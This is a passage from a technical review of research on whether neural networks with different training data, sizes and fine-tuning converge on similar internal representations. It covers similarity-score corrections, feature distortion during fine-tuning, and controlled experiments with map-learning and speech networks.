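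If the effect is real, it is not specific to culture, because ordinary physical words, such as the names of body parts, shifted at least as much as words for festivals, food or religion. Contexture theory suggests a general explanation. A model of fixed width has to divide its capacity between two languages, and mixing in new data changes which features are most useful for prediction, so the best representation of English within the mixture may differ from the best representation of English alone.

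This result is compatible with Park's, because Park compared networks that had all gained additional tasks, while Mukherjee and colleagues compared models with an additional language to models without one. A closer parallel would test whether an English–Chinese and an English–German model resemble each other more than two English-only models do. Their examples hint at the opposite, since some English concepts moved towards one end of a contrast with one second language and towards the other end with another. But they chose those examples to illustrate such reversals, and they do not report how similar the bilingual models are overall.

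## Surveys of trained models: does broader training data go with more similar representations?

Park's experiment varies the tasks under controlled conditions, but it uses small networks in an artificial world. Surveys compare models that other people have already trained, some with tens of billions of parameters. These models were trained on realistic data, but they differ in many ways besides the breadth of that data. Researchers also disagree about whether the models are converging at all, because the answer depends on how one corrects the similarity scores.

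### Similarity and capability

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of tasks and measured the average neighbour overlap within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. This fits the multitask scaling hypothesis, but the study grouped models by how many tasks they could solve, not how many they had trained on.

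They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more the captions it represented as most similar matched the images a vision model represented as most similar. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

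The link between capability and similarity depends on the test images. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Laure Ciernik and colleagues compared the CKA of pairs of vision models with the difference in their accuracy. They found many pairs of strong models with dissimilar representations on ImageNet, but none on single-domain datasets such as flowers. They suggest that varied photographs contain richer context, which allows different strategies to succeed.

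### How model size inflates the scores

More capable models also tend to be larger, and size alone can raise a similarity score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić identify width and depth as the causes.

CKA can be high for wide networks even when their representations are unrelated. If two networks represent 1,024 inputs in unrelated ways, and each representation varies equally along all of its d dimensions, their expected CKA is about d/(d + 1,024), which is 0.16 for 192 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice. The chance level of neighbour overlap is about 1 per cent regardless of width.

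Depth affects the reported similarity because researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the inputs were paired at random:

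1. Compute the score for the real pairs of images and captions, including the maximum over layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer, and compute the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the real score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by zero if s is below τ.

A perfect match still scores 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0. They applied the correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model, and calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability.

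| Score | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other but do not converge on the same overall arrangement, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. The distances between neighbours do not match either. A version of CKA that counts only nearby inputs showed no similarity after the correction.

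### The effect of taking a maximum over layers

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October 2026, Dai Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove a real trend. Their argument starts from the expected CKA of two layers when the inputs are paired at random:

√(P_A · P_B) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of inputs, and P_A and P_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers. A layer's effective dimension is high if its activations vary about equally in many directions. This chance score differs greatly from layer to layer. The threshold for the maximum depends on the layer with the highest chance score, even if the best real match is in another layer.

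A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Two language models have two layers each, which we compare with one layer of a vision model. For simplicity, we set the threshold to the highest chance score.

| Language model | Layer 1: real score (chance) | Layer 2: real score (chance) | Corrected maximum | Corrected score, layer 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
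| Larger | 0.50 (0.05) | 0.45 (0.40) | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The larger model matches the vision model better in layer 1, where almost none of the score is due to chance. But its chance score in layer 2 is high, which raises the threshold to 0.40 and cuts the corrected maximum to half that of the smaller model.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, using the 17 vision models from the earlier study. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

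| Family | Parameters | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the real score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold rose by 0.006. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the last, the corrected and uncorrected trends had the same sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence of the overall arrangement remains an open question.

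Their own results are also fragile. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each had only three sizes, too few for a statistically significant trend. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but this reversed it too. The treatment of extreme activations mattered even more. Huh and colleagues had cut these off before comparing models. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so even the trend that survived the original correction depends on whether extreme activations are cut off.

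### How local the agreement is

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that an image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images may not be very similar to it, because such a small collection may contain nothing closer. For a photograph of a car, a vision model and a language model may both pick the only other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so the two no longer agree.

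When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the finer arrangement within them. They also found that overlap rises with language-model strength but levels off among recent models.

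Shi and colleagues found a similar drop in overlap, from 0.091 to 0.0085, when they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images. Overlap fell more slowly between pairs of vision models, and hardly at all between language models that differed only in their random initialization. A larger collection is therefore a stricter test, and only models with similar training still score well on it.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison of neighbour overlap with CKA confused two distinctions, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global score that ignores distances. This score joins all the inputs in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. After the same correction,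 it also rose with model capacity. The trend flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, and the same happened with neighbour overlap.

This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it seems, because such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbour links.

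Language models' representations agree strongly at a coarse scale but weakly at a local one. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models. They ranked the distances between pairs of sentences in one model, did the same in a second model, and correlated the two rankings. This method let them restrict the calculation to pairs of sentences that were close together.

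| Pairs of sentences included | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Each sentence with its nearest 0.5 per cent | about 0.10 |
| Each sentence with its nearest 20 per cent | about 0.31 |
| All pairs | about 0.53 |

This need not contradict the result of Gröger and colleagues, in which local agreement survived and global agreement mostly did not. Their result concerns how agreement between vision and language models changes with capability, while Wu and Khosla measure how much language models agree at different scales. Sixteen models could agree strongly on the coarse arrangement without the more capable ones agreeing any more than the rest.

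The two studies also measure different aspects of local similarity. The correlation measures how similarly two models rank the distances between nearby sentences. Models can pick the same neighbours but rank these distances differently, and Gröger and colleagues also found no agreement on local distances.

Some of the drop in correlation probably also comes from the narrower range of distances being compared. Height predicts weight well across a whole population, but hardly at all among people between 170 and 172 centimetres tall. Similarly, small differences between two models would change the order of nearly equal distances but not the order of very different ones.

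The drop disappeared when Wu and Khosla grouped sentences by meaning instead of by distance. The correlation was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases and 0.48 across a varied set of sentences.

### Untrained networks can look alike

Models can have highly similar representations without training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and to untrained, randomly initialised models.

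| | Average CKA | Average neighbour overlap (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes the models less similar. The inputs probably contribute too, because two problems that share most of their words are likely to produce similar activations in any transformer, trained or not.

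Measuring how much similarity training adds requires comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design. Untrained networks that process the same text already have related representations. Shuffling the inputs would not correct for this, because it estimates only how much two unrelated representations agree by chance, which for neighbour overlap is less than 1 per cent here.

Other measures give the opposite result. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 vision and language models by the direction from one input's representation to another's. They first rescaled each model's representations to vary equally in all their main directions. They then found the rotation that best matched two models on some of the inputs and tested it on the rest.

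The directions between concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In untrained networks, the directions between individual inputs had a similarity close to zero.

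The rescaling may explain the difference. Untrained networks may share only a few directions with very high variance, such as one that reflects the length of the text. These directions dominate CKA but have little effect after the rescaling. The rescaling also undoes any stretching, so Shang and colleagues' test is close to a test of linear equivalence. Trained models can pass it even if the distances between inputs differ from model to model, so this result is compatible with the weak agreement on distances in other surveys.

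Usama and Chang also found that trained models had more similar representations on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. Models can therefore have similar representations either because they all learned the same information or because they all missed it.

### Faces, scenes and objects

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of similarity in 162 vision models. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects and computed how similar its representations of the photographs were to one another. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, each giving every photograph a non-negative weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, and another to red things.

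To score a dimension, they paired the 50 dimensions of its model one to one with those of every other model, averaged the dimension's similarity to its matches, and subtracted the level expected by chance. A model's *universality* is the average score of its 50 dimensions. Median universality was 0.22, and untrained networks scored close to zero.

Four networks from outside this set differed only in their training images.

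| Training images | Universality |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.056 |
| Scenes | 0.086 |
| OpenImages (varied photographs) | 0.102 |
| ImageNet (mostly objects) | 0.106 |

We would expect this order if broader data led to more common representations. But many of the 162 models trained on the same images as the ImageNet network, and it scored less than half the median. Something other than the data, such as the architecture or training objective the four networks share, must explain much of their low scores.

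The test photographs and the comparison models also favour networks trained on objects. A face network wasn't trained to tell a chair from a table, so its representation of furniture is bound to look unusual next to those of object classifiers. Two face networks might still match each other very closely, even if both have low universality. The comparison can't test this because it includes only one network for each set of images, so it doesn't show that narrow training makes networks learn different representations from one another.

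Across the larger set, Mahner and colleagues found no clear effect of training data. Six models trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, were no more universal than six similar models trained on the usual 1,000 classes. But with so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Seven image–text models with the same architecture and objective but different web datasets had very similar universality scores. Universality was also unrelated to model size and to accuracy on ImageNet.

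Huh and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, whereas universality compares each model with all the others. Strong models can be close to one another without being close to the rest, so the lack of a link between universality and accuracy does not contradict their findings.

Networks trained on narrow tasks had low universality. Mahner and colleagues scored 25 Taskonomy networks, which share an architecture and training photographs but each learned a different task. Average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across types of task. Networks that classified objects or scenes scored highest, and a network that removed noise from images scored lowest. These results agree with the low similarity of Park's single-task networks. However, the photographs all show building interiors, and the survey included no network that learned many tasks from them. The low scores could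 therefore come from the images instead of the tasks.

### Consistency across sets of test images

Ciernik and colleagues find the opposite order for scenes and objects. The similarity of models trained on scenes was more consistent across sets of test images than the similarity of models trained on ImageNet.

Their measure captures how stable the similarities between models are across sets of test images, not how high they are. They compute the CKA of every pair of models on each set, then correlate the values from one set with those from another. The correlation is high if the pairs that are most alike on one set are also the most alike on the other. A made-up example with two groups of three models shows how this stability can differ from agreement between the models.

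| Group | CKA of the three pairs, first test set | The same, second test set | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar models | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 1 |
| Similar models | 0.90, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.92 | −0.5 |

The models in the second group are nearly identical on both sets, but the order of their small differences changes from one set to the other, so their consistency is negative. So models trained on scenes can be more consistent than models trained on ImageNet and still have less common representations. The two surveys are compatible, but together they don't show that training on broader images leads to closer agreement.

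Across the 64 models and all pairs of test sets, the average consistency was 0.76. The training objective mattered most. Models that learned from images without labels were the most consistent, and models trained to classify were the least. Models trained on captioned images, however, had the most similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, so its representation carries over less well to images outside them. If so, the kind of context affects similarity at least as much as the breadth of the images.

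### Models of molecules and materials

Scientific models provide a clearer contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of symbols and others take the three-dimensional positions of its atoms, but the two types had partly similar representations of small molecules.

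Most of the models that use atomic positions learned to predict the energy of inorganic materials. Edamadaka and colleagues tested them on materials like those in their training data and on much larger organic molecules, which most of the models had not been trained on.

On the familiar materials, the more accurate a model was, the more its representation resembled that of the most accurate one. Weak models differed both from the strong ones and from one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, two models with different architectures trained on the same dataset were more alike than two models with the same architecture trained on different datasets.

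On the unfamiliar molecules, the models agreed less about which molecules were nearest neighbours but more about the overall arrangement. Nearly all the models made poor predictions, and their representations contained almost the same limited information. Models with the same architecture now resembled each other most, whatever their training data. Models can therefore agree on inputs far from their training data without having learned the relevant structure. Similarly, two networks that both ignore object size can agree perfectly about everything they still represent.

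This complicates any comparison of broad and narrow training. Two models may score as highly similar on some inputs because neither has learned to handle them. A fair test needs inputs familiar to both models, and there are few of these if one model trained only on a narrow range.

One family of models, MACE-OFF, trained only on small organic molecules. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was unlike those of other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of chemistry. It also did worse than a leading competitor on a more varied test. However, its training energies came from a different quantum-chemical method, so the narrow range of molecules may not be the only cause.

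The most accurate model on materials, UMA Medium, was trained on the broadest data, including materials, molecules and catalysts. But it also has 1.4 billion parameters, nearly nine times as many as the next largest models of its kind. The most accurate model on small molecules was a 26-million-parameter version of Orb V3 trained only on materials. Evidently, a model does not need broad training data to converge on the same representations as other accurate models.

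### Why breadth is hard to isolate

The problem with UMA Medium is common, because developers who collect more varied data usually also train larger models and often change the training objective to suit the data. In the survey by Ciernik and colleagues, only image–text models were trained on the largest datasets, while all the models trained on ImageNet-21K were classifiers. A difference between these groups could come from the images, the amount of data or the objective. Within the language-model families that Shi and colleagues compared, size, width and depth also increase together.

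Surveys include few narrowly trained models. In their main comparison, Ciernik and colleagues included only general-purpose models trained on at least as many images as ImageNet has. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours systems that people find useful. These surveys can show whether very broad training differs from fairly broad training, but the multitask scaling hypothesis may make its clearest predictions for models that have learned only one or two tasks.

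The broad models may also share much of their training data, because separate groups collect text and images from the same web pages. Agreement between the seven image–text models could come from this overlap, from the breadth of each dataset or from the world that the datasets all describe. Mukherjee and colleagues avoided this overlap by training small language models on separate English documents, but the developers of the largest models rarely publish enough about their data for anyone to measure it.

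Finally, a large number of comparisons can make results look more precise than they are. The 204 pairs of vision and language models in the study by Gröger and colleagues include only 12 language models, from three families. If one family has unusual training data or an unusual layer, that affects a large share of the pairs.

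## Narrow fine-tuning in controlled experiments

Pretrained models are usually trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset before use. If varied training makes separate networks alike, this *narrow fine-tuning* might make them less similar. Controlled experiments can test this more directly than surveys, because the researcher chooses the base model and the fine-tuning data, and can repeat the training from other random starts.

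### Three comparisons

Studies of fine-tuning compare different kinds of model pairs, and their results are easy to confuse. A *base comparison* is between a fine-tuned model and its base model. A *sibling comparison* is between two models fine-tuned from the same base. An *independent-base comparison* is between fine-tuned models whose bases were trained separately. Only the independent-base comparison directly tests whether separately trained models learn the same representations, because siblings share all their pretraining.

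The CKA measured for one pair of representations can still limit the possible CKA of another pair. If CKA is converted to an angle by taking its inverse cosine, the angle between two representations is at most the sum of their angles to a third. Suppose two siblings each have a CKA of 0.95 with their shared base. Each is then about 18 degrees from the base, so they are at most about 36 degrees apart, and their CKA is at least 0.80. If they had instead started from two different bases with a CKA of 0.5, which are 60 degrees apart, their CKA after equally small changes could be anywhere from 0 to 0.92. Small changes from a shared base therefore guarantee that siblings remain similar, but small changes from independent bases leave the similarity of the resulting models largely undetermined.

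Two models can also have a high similarity score without sharing a base. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares seven language models from different families, none derived from another, and finds high CKA even after correcting for statistical bias. Versions of these models with random weights scored much lower, 0.46 on average. Usama and Chang found the opposite for untrained models, so the score for untrained models evidently depends on the models, the inputs and the version of the score used.

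Kwok and colleagues repeated their experiment with slightly altered copies of a pretrained network. After fine-tuning the copies, they measured the *barrier* between them, which is the largest rise in loss along a straight line from one set of weights to the other. Copies of a fully pretrained image classifier stayed much closer together than copies of a network with random weights.

Longer pretraining did not always help language models. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. A shared base makes the models fine-tuned from it likely to agree, but how likely depends on the base and the task.

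### Feature distortion

The standard explanation of how narrow data damages a representation dates from 2022. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed a linear network with two layers,

f(x) = v·(Bx)

where the matrix B turns an input x into features and the output weights v turn the features into a prediction. Pretraining has already found a good B, while v starts at random or at zero because the task is new. For a training example x with correct answer y, gradient descent changes B by

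c · (y − v·Bx) · v xᵀ

where c depends on the step size. This shifts the features of any other input u by an amount proportional to x·u. If u is perpendicular to all the fine-tuning inputs, its features do not change at all. But the output weights, which apply to every input, do change. They come to fit the new features of the fine-tuning inputs, and no longer fit the old features of the rest. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

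For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct answer is their sum. The network has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and pretraining has set both b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature equals the sum. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1.

| Training | Output weight v | b₁ | b₂ | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
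| Output weight only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All weights together | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Output weight first, then all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When all the weights train together, v and b₁ both change as the prediction rises from 0 to 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The data do not affect b₂. The fine-tuned network's prediction is correct for (1, 0) but wrong for (0, 1), although its pretrained feature was ideal for both.

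Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are good enough and v starts at random, this error stays above zero throughout fine-tuning, outside some special cases, so stopping early doesn't remove it. They recommend training the output layer first and then the whole network. In tests on ten sets of images that differed from the fine-tuning images, average accuracy was 59 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning, 66 per cent for training only the output layer, and 69 per cent for the two-step method.

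In another experiment, a network was fine-tuned to sort animals into 17 categories, with some kinds of animal in each category used for training and others held back. For bears, the training photographs showed black bears and sloth bears, and the held-back ones showed brown bears and polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds by 0.0188 on average and those of held-back kinds by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar kinds will move more, and they did, but the difference was small. Photographs of polar bears and black bears have a lot in common, so training a real network on one also changes its features for the other. The two-step method moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far.

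The linear analysis has consequences for the other two comparisons, though Kumar and colleagues did not test them. Siblings fine-tuned on different narrow datasets should still have identical features for inputs perpendicular to both datasets. If two independent bases differ along a direction absent from the fine-tuning data, fine-tuning should preserve that difference because the data have no influence on it. Similarly, when a classifier has too few outputs, the data have no influence on the directions those outputs leave free.

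*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a nonlinear network that already has all but one of the features a new task requires. In this network, training the output layer first only delays the distortion of the old features. The best output weights for the old features alone partly compensate for the missing one, so they have to change again once it appears, and ordinary training then changes the old features as well. In simulations with 20 old features, the two-step method distorted them about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

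Training the hidden layer much more slowly than the output layer almost eliminated the distortion, and the network still learned the new feature. Boursier and Flammarion prove that in an idealised version of this method, the number of examples needed does not depend on how many features the network already has. All the methods that trained the hidden layer reached nearly zero training loss, so the loss could not be used to tell which ones had damaged the old features.

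*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) derives four regimes for a simple linear network, which differ in how much fine-tuning reuses features from pretraining and how much it refines them. The scale of the weights before pretraining determines the regime.

The damage also varies between real models. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that in 28 of 109 conditions, fine-tuning models of brain recordings gave lower accuracy than training only an output layer. One model, EEGPT, lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, while another, CBraMod, gained accuracy in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, but it infers this from accuracy rather than from measuring the features.

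### New cities on an old map

Park asked whether fine-tuning on one task can add new items to a representation that many tasks share. Park started with the network trained on all seven geometric tasks, in which the world map was clearly visible, then invented 100 cities, called them Atlantis, and placed them in the middle of the Atlantic. The new cities don't change the answers to any of the old questions, so a network that stores all cities on one map would only need to add 100 points.

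Park fine-tuned the network on 100,000 questions from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city. The data also included 20,000 of the original questions, to prevent forgetting, and a few hundred examples of every task without Atlantis. Park then tested the network on Atlantis questions from all seven tasks. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the base, and 1 meant the network handled Atlantis as well as it handled ordinary cities.

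Each fine-tuned model was tested on every task. Fine-tuning on angles improved the answers to Atlantis questions in all tasks. Fine-tuning on distances improved only the answers to distance questions. This is surprising, because distances to known cities are enough to locate a new one, so the data contained the information needed for the other tasks. The network did not store that information where it could use it for those tasks.

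Park trained networks from scratch on single tasks, and the CKA between two of these networks partly predicted transfer between their tasks. The less alike the two networks were, the less fine-tuning on one task tended to help with the other, even though the fine-tuned network had learned all seven tasks together. The distance task's single-task representations were the least similar to those of the other tasks, and Park calls such tasks *divergent*.

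Park next fine-tuned the network on each of the 21 possible pairs of tasks. If the tasks do not interfere, the pair should do as well on any test task as the better of its two members does alone:

improvement from tasks j and k = max(improvement from j, improvement from k)

Some task pairs fell well short of this *best-teacher* expectation on most test tasks, and all of these pairs included the distance task. Adding distance questions to the fine-tuning data thus undid some of the benefit of the other task. The same happened in a network twice as wide, so a lack of capacity is probably not the cause.

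Park fitted a linear rule that predicts coordinates from the representations of 4,000 ordinary cities, then applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The rule placed them fairly well after fine-tuning on pairs without distance, but its errors were nearly ten times as large after fine-tuning on pairs with distance. When Park included Atlantis in pretraining, the rule located its cities as accurately as any others, so their position in the ocean did not cause the larger errors.

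Park suggests that training on distances makes the model encode new cities along directions of the representation that the other tasks don't use. Park stresses that the evidence for this is correlational. Nobody has shown that making a task's representation more similar to the others would improve transfer. Only one of the seven tasks clearly diverges, so some other peculiarity of distance questions could be responsible.

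The experiment compares new items with old ones inside a single network, so it too makes none of the three comparisons. It concerns where a network stores new information. It suggests that a sibling comparison, between one copy of the base fine-tuned on angles and another fine-tuned on distances, might find that the two represent all the ordinary cities similarly but Atlantis differently. A similarity score computed only on ordinary cities would miss this difference.

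### The same pretraining from 278 random starts

Park's fine-tuning runs all started from the same base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 networks on similar questions about the same cities, varying only the initial weights and the order of the training data.

The fine-tuning task was new to all the networks. Given four cities, they had to find the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. Yang and Park divided the cities into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world. Each fine-tuning question used four cities from one group. The test questions mixed the groups, so a network could answer them only if it had both groups on a common map. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

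The networks' final pretraining losses were all within a 5 per cent band, but their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives 0.06, and always giving the most common answer gives 0.10. Yang and Park set 0.205 as the threshold for real generalisation, and only 62 of the 278 networks passed it. Nearly all the networks learned the fine-tuning task, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions within a group.

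This comparison uses networks with independent bases, but it measures their accuracy, not their representations. Yang and Park present the differences between representations as maps, without similarity scores. The maps diverge early in pretraining and stay different until the end. To measure how much the base matters, they picked 43 of the networks at random and fine-tuned each ten times with the data in different orders. The choice of base accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions. Networks fine-tuned from the same base therefore behaved much more alike than networks with independent bases.

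It was hard to tell in advance which networks would do well. Of the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that reached an accuracy of at least 0.30. Simple summaries of the representation, such as its effective dimension or how well a linear rule could read the coordinates, barely correlated with the outcome. The best predictor was how well a linear rule could read the answer to the new task from the network before any fine-tuning. The 27 networks that scored highest on this included seven of the 15, well above chance but less than half.

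Changing the representation directly gives stronger evidence that it matters. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Adding coordinates shuffled among the cities left accuracy at 0.17.

The researchers also tried to transfer a good representation from a successful network to networks that had generalised poorly. In *representation distillation*, a network continues pretraining and is then fine-tuned, both with an added penalty on the distance between its layer-5 activations and those of the successful network. In *behaviour distillation*, the network learns to match the successful network's output probabilities instead.

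| Network | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | After behaviour distillation | After representation distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weak network | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Second weak network | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Behaviour distillation did bring the two weak networks' predictions closer to those of the successful network, reducing the KL divergence from 0.060 to 0.026 for one and from 0.095 to 0.021 for the other. But as in the distillation experiments of Nielsen and colleagues, matching predictions more closely did not give the weak networks the abilities that the teacher's representation made possible. Even copying the representation recovered only part of the teachers' ability, as the teachers had scored at least 0.40. The copied representation was also fragile. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty before fine-tuning, accuracy ended at 0.13 and 0.10.

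This fragility is consistent with Yang and Park's explanation that, in ordinary fine-tuning, a network whose representation doesn't suit the new task can still fit the data by changing it. In the 276 runs with saved weights, networks whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to generalise worse (correlation −0.40). When Yang and Park penalised changes to the representation, many networks with poor representations could no longer learn even the questions within a group. Networks that still learned these questions usually answered the mixed questions better too.

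The researchers repeated the distillation with the Pythia language models, which include ten training runs of the same design from different random starts. The fine-tuning text stated which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. The models then had to name the country for people whose country the text had never stated. In the smaller of two sizes, with 160 million parameters, the weakest run scored 0.22. Penalising departures from its own layer-10 representation raised the score to 0.26, and training that representation to be closer to a stronger run's raised it to 0.40. Copying an early layer gave no improvement over the penalty alone.

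### A relation missing from pretraining

Yang and Park also pretrained networks on a corpus in which no statement involved both an American city and a city elsewhere. The tasks and cities were the same as before.

These networks learned a map of each group, but the corpus contains little information about how the two maps fit together. One network could place them side by side, and another could shift or flip one of them. The networks are not completely free to arrange the maps, because one of the pretraining tasks uses *Manhattan distance*, the east–west distance plus the north–south distance, which generally changes when a map is rotated. Yang and Park therefore describe the relation between the maps as weakly constrained and do not claim to have proved that learning it is impossible.

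None of the 30 fine-tuning runs from such networks passed the threshold on mixed questions. Supplying the missing statements after pretraining did not help either. Yang and Park trained the networks further on all seven original tasks, now with questions that involved both groups, before testing them on the new task. The two maps blurred together but did not merge into one, and all 25 runs stayed below the threshold. Representation distillation from a network pretrained on mixed groups did work, raising accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32, so the architecture can hold a common map.

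Seven tasks were not enough when none of them connected the two groups, which supports the point from nonlinear ICA that contexts have to differ in the right ways. The timing of the variety may also matter. The identifiability theorems describe a learner that has found the best fit to all its data, so the order of the data makes no difference. In these networks, however, the same kind of statement had a different effect during pretraining than afterwards. The later training was also much shorter, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing relation could never be learned.

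### A forgotten first language

A study of speech recognition shows how much of an early representation can survive much longer retraining. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modeled children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language. They trained networks to transcribe one language and then switched abruptly to another, using about 1,000 hours each of French, German and English. In the main example, a network learned German for 8,400 updates and then only French. All its weights carried over to the French training, and the learning rate never fell, so a slowdown in learning could not have preserved the German representation.

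After 4,000 updates on French, the network predicted the next piece of a German word with 25.9 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 25.4 per cent when the decoder received scrambled audio representations, so the decoder was no longer getting useful information about German from the sound. The network's final accuracy in French was 93.6 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for a network trained only on French.

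Plantinga and colleagues compared the switched networks with networks trained separately on a single language. This is close to an independent-base comparison, except that only one network in each pair had changed languages. They gave both networks 500 German recordings and correlated the similarities between recordings in one network with those in the other, much as Wu and Khosla did for sentences.

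Two reference values make the scores interpretable. The upper reference is the similarity of two networks trained on the same language from different random starts. The lower reference is the similarity of a network trained only on French and one trained only on German. If French training had erased every trace of German, the switched network's similarity to a German network should equal the lower reference.

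The switched network quickly became almost as similar to French-only networks as they were to one another. Its similarity to German networks fell, then levelled off after about 15,000 updates on French. In the first four of the encoder's 12 layers, this similarity settled 8.3 per cent of the way from the lower reference to the upper one (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 13.7), while in the other eight it fell almost to the lower reference.

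Even this small remainder may not be specific to German. Networks trained on English and then French, with no German, scored 6.3 per cent on the same comparison. The two confidence intervals overlap, so most of the trace could come from sounds that German and English share. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language, then declined slightly with further training.

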